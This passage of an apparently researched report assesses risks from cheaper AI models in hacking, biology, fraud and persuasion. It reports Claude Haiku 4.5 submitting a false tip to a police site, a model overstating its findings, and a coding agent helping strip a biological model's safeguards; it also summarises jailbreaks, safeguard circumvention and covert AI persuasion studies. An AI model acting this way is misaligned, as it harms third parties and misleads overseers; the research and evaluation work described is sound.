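| Checking: ruling out false alarms | Four of six were usually wrong about repaired code; a scaffold helped | Probably |
| Repair: fixing the flaw | GPT-OSS-120b suggested the right fix for OpenBSD | Hardly tested |
| Building an attack | They described attacks but built none | Yes, a great deal |

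Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Some of the increase may reflect greater spending, since Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

Users' reports conflict. The security company XBOW had early access to Mythos Preview, and *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) calls the model "a major advance" at finding possible flaws, especially from source code. But when Mythos scanned curl, a program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos was better than earlier AI tools. Those tools had already scanned curl, one of the most heavily checked programs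 in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. Its skill at building attacks helps here, because a working attack proves a flaw is real. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 suspected flaws they reviewed, or 91%.

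That figure doesn't measure the model's specificity, which is how often it passes sound code. It also may not be typical of the model's other reports, since more than 21,000 had received no outside review by late May and Anthropic says it sends the most severe findings to reviewers first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that nobody can tell whether the published examples are representative without the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output. (Bruce Schneier, who runs the site, reportedly advises AISLE.) According to SecurityWeek, XBOW found that Mythos Preview tends to overstate the practical importance of its findings.

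The ranking of models also changes with the kind of flaw. In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on a common website flaw that lets one user open another user's records. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 cases. Mythos found 20 of them, the open-weight Kimi K3 about 35 and Claude Opus 5 about 55. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small closed model, found about 50 at $3.35 a run, compared with $22.23 for Opus 5. GLM-5.3 is much better at building attacks than its predecessor, GLM-5.2, but found fewer of these flaws.

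These results are unfair to Mythos in some ways. It was available only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored its answers by a different method. The scaffold alone can also greatly affect results. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws with the best of three scaffolds as with the worst, a larger difference than between the best and worst models in their basic set-ups.

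**Building an attack.** When Carlini and colleagues had models turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference on 898 flaws, with some standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview built working attacks on 157 of them in the time allowed, and Opus 4.6 on 15. On ExploitBench, every model could trigger the flaws, and the models differed only in how well they could exploit them after that.

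Anthropic's researchers ran these tests of Claude models, but outside academics led the design of the two newer benchmarks. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well models build attacks. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

The small models in AISLE's experiment gave plausible accounts of how an attack on FreeBSD might work, but Fort never had them build or run one. Fort accepts that Mythos Preview may be well ahead at building attacks, but argues that this lead matters less to defenders, who mainly need to find and repair flaws. The lead matters a great deal for who can do harm. A skilled attacker could use a cheap model to find a flaw and build the attack by hand, but a beginner would need the model to do both.

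In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Judging by AISI's simulated attacks, Kimi K3.1 Pro made that level of ability widely available in under six months.

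## How much do cheaper models help someone trying to make a biological weapon?

The best cheaper models now score at least as high on written biology tests as the frontier models of mid-2025 did. Those frontier models made novices several times better at written and computer-based tasks, but at most modestly better at laboratory work. No published trial seems to have compared a cheaper model with a frontier one, so the argument that cheaper models would help as much is based on test scores. Specialised biological models are a separate concern, because they cost little to train and general tests of AI ability don't cover them.

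### Why researchers measure uplift

In biology, a person has to do the physical work, so researchers measure how much a model helps that person, which is called uplift. A model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, so testers can put it in a simulated network and see how far it gets.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express this as a ratio:

uplift = performance with AI / performance without AI

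Uplift is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it, so a ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. The recommended test compares people alone, the model alone, and people using the model, because a person who only copies out the model's answers has added nothing. The ratio can be misleading when few people succeed. For example, it is infinite if one person in a hundred succeeds with AI and nobody succeeds without it.

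The Virology Capabilities Test is a written test about practical problems in virology laboratories. The leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. METR (2026) says companies used to rely on such tests to rule out danger, since a model that knew less than an expert probably couldn't replace one. Now that models beat the experts, companies can no longer use the tests this way. But a model's high score doesn't show that a beginner could do the work with its help. Beginners may not know what to ask, may not notice when an answer is wrong, and can't gain hands-on skill from written answers alone.

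In uplift studies, researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set harmless tasks that require similar skills. Nobody knows exactly how well success at these tasks predicts success at making a weapon.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, or SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. Ten people without a scientific background worked through sets of difficult biology questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, typically did one long computing task each under a single condition. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

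The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. On the virology test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, novices with models 25.3% and experts 32.5%.

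Models showed no benefit on one task, a long virology exercise in which both groups received the key scientific paper at the start. The group without models scored slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, with the paper in hand, participants mainly had to read rather than search for information. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks came from models helping people find the right source, which matters less for someone who already knows the literature.

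The study can't show whether weaker models helped less, because participants could switch between models or check one against another. The options included OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study. It had no significant effect on the results, but only 11% of participants used it. A proper comparison would assign each person one model at random.

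### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less uplift. The research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters switched off. Participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions, using harmless materials, on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence.

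Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure, compared with five of the 76 people without models. The table compares the trial with some of Zhang and colleagues' results.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| DNA design on a computer | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
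| Long virology exercise, key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. People who had them were further along at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks gives an estimated 1.4-fold uplift on a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

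The upper end of that interval makes a fivefold effect unlikely for those models and those users. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Before the results came out, forecasters had overestimated both the novices and the models, expecting 27% of the group with models and 12% of the other group to complete the core tasks.

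Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which supports the idea that laboratory work depends on skills people learn by watching and doing. But some participants failed because they started with a plan that could not have worked. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task began with a planning step that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having completed this step, and 12 of them later succeeded in the laboratory. However, only 29 had started their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count.

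Many of the bad plans came from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions. A repeat of the trial with these newer models might find more uplift, though better plans would not necessarily fix whatever else went wrong for the participants who had bad plans.

British government researchers are more worried about laboratory uplift. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more did better. Heavier users in these studies may simply have been more persistent, and Active Site found no link between use and success. The institute also found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan, which resembles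 Zhang and colleagues' result. In chemistry, the published evidence is mostly about models' knowledge. The institute found that models beat people with PhDs on open-ended chemistry questions, as they had already done in biology.

### Catching up with the models in the trials

The frontier models in these studies date from mid-2025. Cheaper models have since matched them on general tests, and even some that run on a home graphics card come close. Results on biology tests are similar.

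Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam, on the molecular biology test that Zhang and colleagues used. Each of the 200 questions offers four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. A score of 33% beats the median expert answering questions in their own field. All 13 models scored above 43%, and Kimi K3 scored highest at 59.3%. Seven beat the 49.2% that models achieved in Zhang and colleagues' study, though the two teams may have run the test differently, so small differences mean little.

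*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Code World Model, a small 32-billion-parameter model that Meta built for programming, did about as well as human experts on the tests of virology and human pathogens. It scored no better than other open models, so this ability was not unusual.

A novice using one of today's better open-weight models would therefore probably get at least as much help as the novices in the trials did. That means a lot of help with written work and, judging by the Active Site trial, a little with laboratory work.

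Frontier models have also improved, and their developers are more concerned than they were. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) summarises the companies' own ratings. Anthropic considers Claude Opus 4.8 plausibly able to help people with basic technical training make a known type of biological weapon, but does not consider it to have crossed the company's threshold for helping experts make new ones. OpenAI puts GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry, while Google rates Gemini 3.1 Pro below its own critical level. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to ten months, the best of them either match these models already or will within months.

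### Refusals in biology

Developers of closed models have put more work into blocking biological misuse than almost any other kind. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to get around the first system's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for the second's. They have succeeded with every system they have tested, but a novice would presumably take far longer. The experts got around the safeguards on open-weight models very quickly.

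CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered fewer than the other Chinese models tested, but far more than the American ones, and in more detail. Publicly known tricks for getting round refusals often made its answers less detailed. CAISI graded whether the model answered and how fully, but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the results show how willing the model is to help but give little evidence of how useful its help would be. They also understate what a determined user could get from a copy trained not to refuse.

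Marshall and colleagues wrote 542 questions to measure refusals more precisely. A model should answer 249 of them only for specially vetted biosecurity researchers and another 149 only for verified scientists. It should answer the remaining 144 for anyone, because they are harmless even though some sound alarming. Marshall and colleagues warn that a malicious user can put each question to whichever model will answer it. One capable model with weak refusals can therefore undo much of the benefit of strict refusals in the others.

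Refusals have so far been a weak barrier even for closed models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. The study used models from mid-2025, and several companies have strengthened their safeguards since.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous they could become if misused. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats. This is a much more demanding test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests, because it imitates an adversary who has the model's parameters and knows how to train it.

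The altered model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" level for biology. The altered model was perhaps slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Both comparisons are less reassuring now, because open-weight models have passed o3 in general ability and OpenAI places its own newer models in the "High" category. Repeating the experiment on a more recent open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, would give much better evidence about the present danger than the original result.

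The second comparison, with models already available, has become a common argument for release. Reflection AI uses it for Beam, rating the model's effect on biological risk as "Limited" because Beam adds little to what comparable open-weight models can do. This is a reasonable judgement about one model, since Beam came eighth of 13 on the molecular biology test and keeping it private would hardly have hindered anyone. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest open-weight rivals, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no single assessment would show.

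METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and relying on quick tests in between, but the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, during which AI companies released several new models. METR also assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial shows that its model is dangerous. That is possible with a closed model, but the developer of an open-weight model has to judge the risk correctly before release.

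### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also remove hazardous material from the training data. This is more promising in biology than in hacking, where much of the dangerous skill is ordinary programming. Marshall and colleagues argue that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe, and they offer their question set as a guide to what developers should exclude.

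In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about such threats and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also substantially resisted relearning the missing knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after training, failed after less than a tenth as much further training.

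However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool, so filtering protects most against users who don't know what to look for. It is also unclear whether the result holds for models hundreds of times larger, which may be able to work out some of the missing information. The UK AI Security Institute describes the evidence as early and says it remains unclear how targeted and effective the technique can be in practice.

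Few leading open-weight developers seem to have adopted training-data filtering for biology. Reflection AI filtered personal data and sexual content out of Beam's training data but postponed filters aimed at particular harms until future models. One developer's filtering can't do much if an equally capable model without the filter is available, which is also true of Moonshot's removal of hacking material.

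### Specialised biological models

Some AI models, such as AlphaFold and Evo 2, work with biology directly. Evo 2 learned from DNA much as a language model learns from text. Many of these models can't answer a question in English, so they would score zero on the tests behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a ranking of general models misses them. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 AI models in biology, most commonly for designing proteins and small molecules.

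Biological models such as AlphaFold are cheap to train compared with language models. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a paper by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black published by the research group GovAI, estimates that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Three graduate students built Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months. Data can be far more expensive. The public collection of protein structures that AlphaFold learned from took decades to assemble and cost about $12 billion.

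Until recently, people who worry about biological weapons treated language models and biological models separately. Language models might "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge that only experts used to have, while biological models might "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design something worse than anything in nature. Righetti and colleagues argue that coding agents are blurring this division, because an agent can operate a biological model for someone who lacks the training, help remove the model's safeguards, or help build a new biological model.

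They tested the second possibility on Evo 2. Its developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data so that the model would be poor at working with them. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, spent a weekend using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to train Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had excluded. This cost about $760, and the agent never refused.

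It is less certain how well the retraining worked. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. On the training viruses, the median fell from 3.61 to 2.44. On viruses the model hadn't seen, it fell only from 3.60 to 3.09, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent also had published code to work from, while an earlier team of experts did the same thing over several weeks without it. Righetti and colleagues think the altered model poses little danger, since other public models are already better at the relevant tasks. The experiment does show that a safeguard can weaken when it depends on retraining being difficult.

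Agents still struggle to operate these biological models well. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that agents can use protein-design tools effectively but don't do so consistently. If they improve, a cheap language model and a cheap biological model could together do something that neither could do alone, and testing each separately wouldn't reveal it. According to Righetti and colleagues, fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases come with a biosecurity assessment. They recommend restricting access to the most dangerous new datasets, because a shortage of suitable data may limit how much such models can help an attacker.

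### Skill, materials and equipment

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. An attacker also needs materials and equipment, which a model can't supply. Laws can restrict access to these, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders.

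The Active Site trial gives this argument considerable support. Only about 6% of the novices completed the core sequence, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and the tasks were kept separate and in some cases simplified. A real attacker would also have to set up the laboratory, obtain the materials without attracting attention and make all the stages work together. The models' advantage on written tests made little difference to people struggling with the practical work.

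Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, 2026) reply that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They contend that the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills. The trial also offers some support for their view, since more than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be much harder. The low completion rate for the whole sequence suggests that combining such skills is more difficult, at least within eight weeks.

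Complete novices may also be the wrong people to study. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and people with this training already have many of the practical skills that the trial's participants lacked. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They may also need less help, so a cheaper model could be enough. Trained people are harder to recruit for trials, and success at original research is harder to define, so how much models help them in the laboratory is still largely a guess.

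## What harm is done with models far below the frontier?

Fraud, fake sexual images and political persuasion don't require the best AI models. People have used old or small models for all three, and fraud and fake sexual images are already widespread. Most incidents hurt one person or one organisation, though. Many of the methods also worked before modern AI existed, so it is much less clear how much extra harm the models cause.

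### Phishing

In a phishing attack, a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent four kinds of phishing email to 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities. The participants expected marketing emails and didn't know that the researchers would track their clicks. For the AI-written emails, OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web and wrote a profile of each target, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the profile into a personal message.

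The AI's emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails by human experts. Help from a person raised the AI's rate only to 56%. An ordinary spam email got 12%. Each group had about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI's emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. But that tailoring is AI's main advantage for a criminal, since doing it by hand for thousands of emails would take far too long.

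Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which runs on a home graphics card, scores 15 points higher on the ECI than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024. The index doesn't measure phishing, but a model that far ahead in general ability can probably write phishing emails at least as convincing as Sonnet's.

Phishing also worked before chatbots, and someone who sends enough crude emails will find victims without any AI. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) covers 192,840 simulated phishing emails that 19,341 employees received between June 2016 and February 2020. The employees clicked on 12.47% of the emails, almost the same rate as for the ordinary spam in the 2024 experiment.

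*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them fell for at least one. One successful email, written by Meta's AI in fewer than 75 words, offered free coffee at a charity event. Writing such an email hardly requires a frontier model. Volunteers clicked on 8 of 91 emails from Meta's models, 1 of 22 from Claude and none of 33 from OpenAI's GPT. These numbers are too small to rank the models.

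The models differed more clearly in how often they complied with requests to write phishing emails. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least often. Each of the other four models tested, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek's V3.1, complied at least 70% of the time with at least one style of request, so a fraudster can use one of those instead.

### Romance scams

In a romance scam, a fraudster spends weeks building a relationship online and then persuades the victim to invest in a fake scheme. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies, tasks that don't need the latest model.

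Gressel and colleagues also had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the agent's messages, with GPT-4o used for summaries and as a backup. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partner 18%, a difference of about six people. The human partners had six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better.

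In the scam operation that Gressel and colleagues mapped, about 87% of the staff handled the early, scripted conversations, which a model could largely take over. Insiders said that forced labour was cheaper than paying to use a model. Forced labour is unlikely to stay cheaper if the cost of a given level of model ability keeps falling about 13-fold a year. Gressel and colleagues expect skilled humans to keep handling the final stage, when the scammers take the money.

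### Malware that calls a small model

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found emails to government officials that carried a malicious program called LameHug. The program used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters (The Hacker News, 2025). LameHug sent fixed task descriptions to the model through the hosting company Hugging Face, and the model generated commands for the victim's computer. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, LameHug ran these commands to collect documents and system information, which it sent to the attackers. Security Affairs' *LameHug* quotes CERT-UA's assessment, made with moderate confidence, that the attackers were APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence.

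The model's contribution was modest, since a programmer could have written the same commands in advance. IBM researchers quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* suggest that producing commands during an attack could still make detection harder, because the attackers can change tactics without sending new software. But LameHug depended on a hosting company that could cut off its access.

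In August 2025, the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first known ransomware to use AI. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. PromptLock used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model that an attacker could run privately, to write the scripts that searched, copied and encrypted files. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, so it shows what a small model can do but isn't evidence that criminals were using one this way.

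In both programs, the model wrote short and fairly simple code. Building new browser exploits, as GLM-5.3 did, takes a much more capable model.

### Sexual images and companion chatbots

Making a fake sexual image requires an image model, and a frontier language model would add little. The DeepNude app, which appeared in 2019, turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Puri notes that it used a variant of pix2pix, a lightweight image model, and that copies of the app still contribute to sexual extortion.

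Offenders also use open-weight image models to make sexual images of children. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, reported finding more than 20,000 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month. It found that offenders favoured Stable Diffusion, which runs on a home computer, where no company can monitor its use. The pictures can severely harm the person they depict even if nobody believes they are real.

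Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, can harm users even when no criminal is involved. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. The service ran on the company's own conversational models. Garcia's claims about the cause of his death are allegations, and individual cases can't show how common such harm is.

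Gressel and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can become attached to a model that is no longer at the frontier. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the partner running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and one called the experience "almost addictive". A chatbot that remembers details and always responds warmly may be enough to create attachment. Noticing that a user is in danger and responding well may take more ability, so a cheaper model could be riskier for a vulnerable person than a more capable one.

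### How much model size matters for persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

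Larger models were more persuasive, but only modestly. Each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points:

gain in persuasion = 1.59 × log₁₀(ratio of training compute)

The researchers estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 280 times as much training compute as Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. According to the formula, that extra compute adds 3.9 points. Later training can matter almost as much. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points.

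To make the small model more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues then trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, Llama-3.1-8B wrote at least 12 replies, and the second model chose the most promising one. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o, and its training used 56,283 conversations with real people, so the experiment doesn't show that a small model can match a large one by itself. Open-weight models have since passed GPT-4o in general ability. A propagandist could now probably build the whole system from downloadable models, but would still need similar data.

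The most persuasive models also made the most factual claims. A model told to use facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one given a basic instruction, whereas tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The extra claims were often wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence.

### What the 2026 persuasion studies add

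*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The first experiment, in August 2025, included Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, and compared the models with political campaign videos. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the share of people who took the side it argued for.

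| Persuader | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 |

The minimum-wage figure for the video comes from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants. Many of the differences between models are within the margin of error, but the cheaper Gemini model clearly performed about as well as the others.

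Grok 4 was again the least persuasive of four models in a second experiment that November. Yet its maker, xAI, had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge. Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general ability have made models much more persuasive, but judging by their ranking, test scores seem to be a poor guide to which model persuades best. They also found that telling models to use facts had no overall benefit, which conflicts with the 2025 result.

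The best models can now persuade people more effectively than experts can in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared large models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence, both compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

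This advantage seems to come from writing a lot very quickly. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Small models can also write long messages quickly, so they might share much of the advantage, but the study didn't include any. The models' effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

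Outside a paid experiment, few people have long political arguments with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Four in ten people in this group never saw a message about basic income. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by a single openly persuasive conversation.

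Velez and colleagues also compared the two models behind their chatbot in a separate experiment with openly persuasive conversations. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.815, with overlapping margins of error. By these estimates, a propagandist who chose Claude would have about one and a half times the effect per conversation, but getting people to talk to the chatbot at all matters much more than which model it uses.

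### Mistakes in hiring, health care and police work

Organisations can do harm when they use cheaper models to make or inform important decisions. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested how three open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters ranked job applicants' CVs. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests. An employer could use such a model to reject thousands of applicants without anyone intending to discriminate.

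Companies have built medical note-taking tools on Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech recognition model, whose largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters. Allison Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. In a busy hospital, that could put many false statements into medical records. Part of the danger here comes from the cheaper model's weakness, since a better model would probably make fewer such errors.

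Official decisions can go badly wrong without any AI model. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used these estimates to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The harm came from using a crude calculation to decide what people owed.

Models that act on websites can also cause trouble by themselves. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during the company's evaluations and internal use. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and frontier models had passed its ECI score 16 months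 before the incident. To submit the tip, it needed only internet access and the ability to fill in a form.

### Are small models a neglected danger?

Puri argues that rules based on computing power overlook small models, and points to how quickly those models improve. Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the size a model needed to average 35% across six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. Puri also cites evidence that small models can deceive people. In one study, participants recognised fake faces made by StyleGAN2, an image model with under a billion parameters, only about 60% of the time.

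Puri then estimated how much computing power harmful campaigns would need, basing each estimate on a real case. The disinformation estimate was based on a network of automated accounts that posted roughly 50,000 to 100,000 messages about Brexit. Puri broke each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured the computation each piece took on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. Repeated simulations with different assumptions gave a range for each campaign. Ten V100s, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than the highest estimate for any campaign.

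These calculations show that the material is cheap to produce, but not that it would work. Nobody can tell from the number of posts how many votes a campaign changed, and Velez and colleagues' results suggest that reaching people is harder than producing the material. Many of the harms existed before modern AI, so the total damage from fraud or disinformation overstates what small models add.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that the risk a model creates depends on how often attackers use it and how much damage they do with it, as well as on its ability. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it saves money, lets them reach more victims, needs little skill or helps them avoid defences.

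AI-written phishing seems to meet all these conditions, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another organisation's count fell sharply that year after a provider of free web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda therefore suspect that writing emails was never the main bottleneck. Some scammers may prefer clumsy emails because only the most gullible people reply to them.

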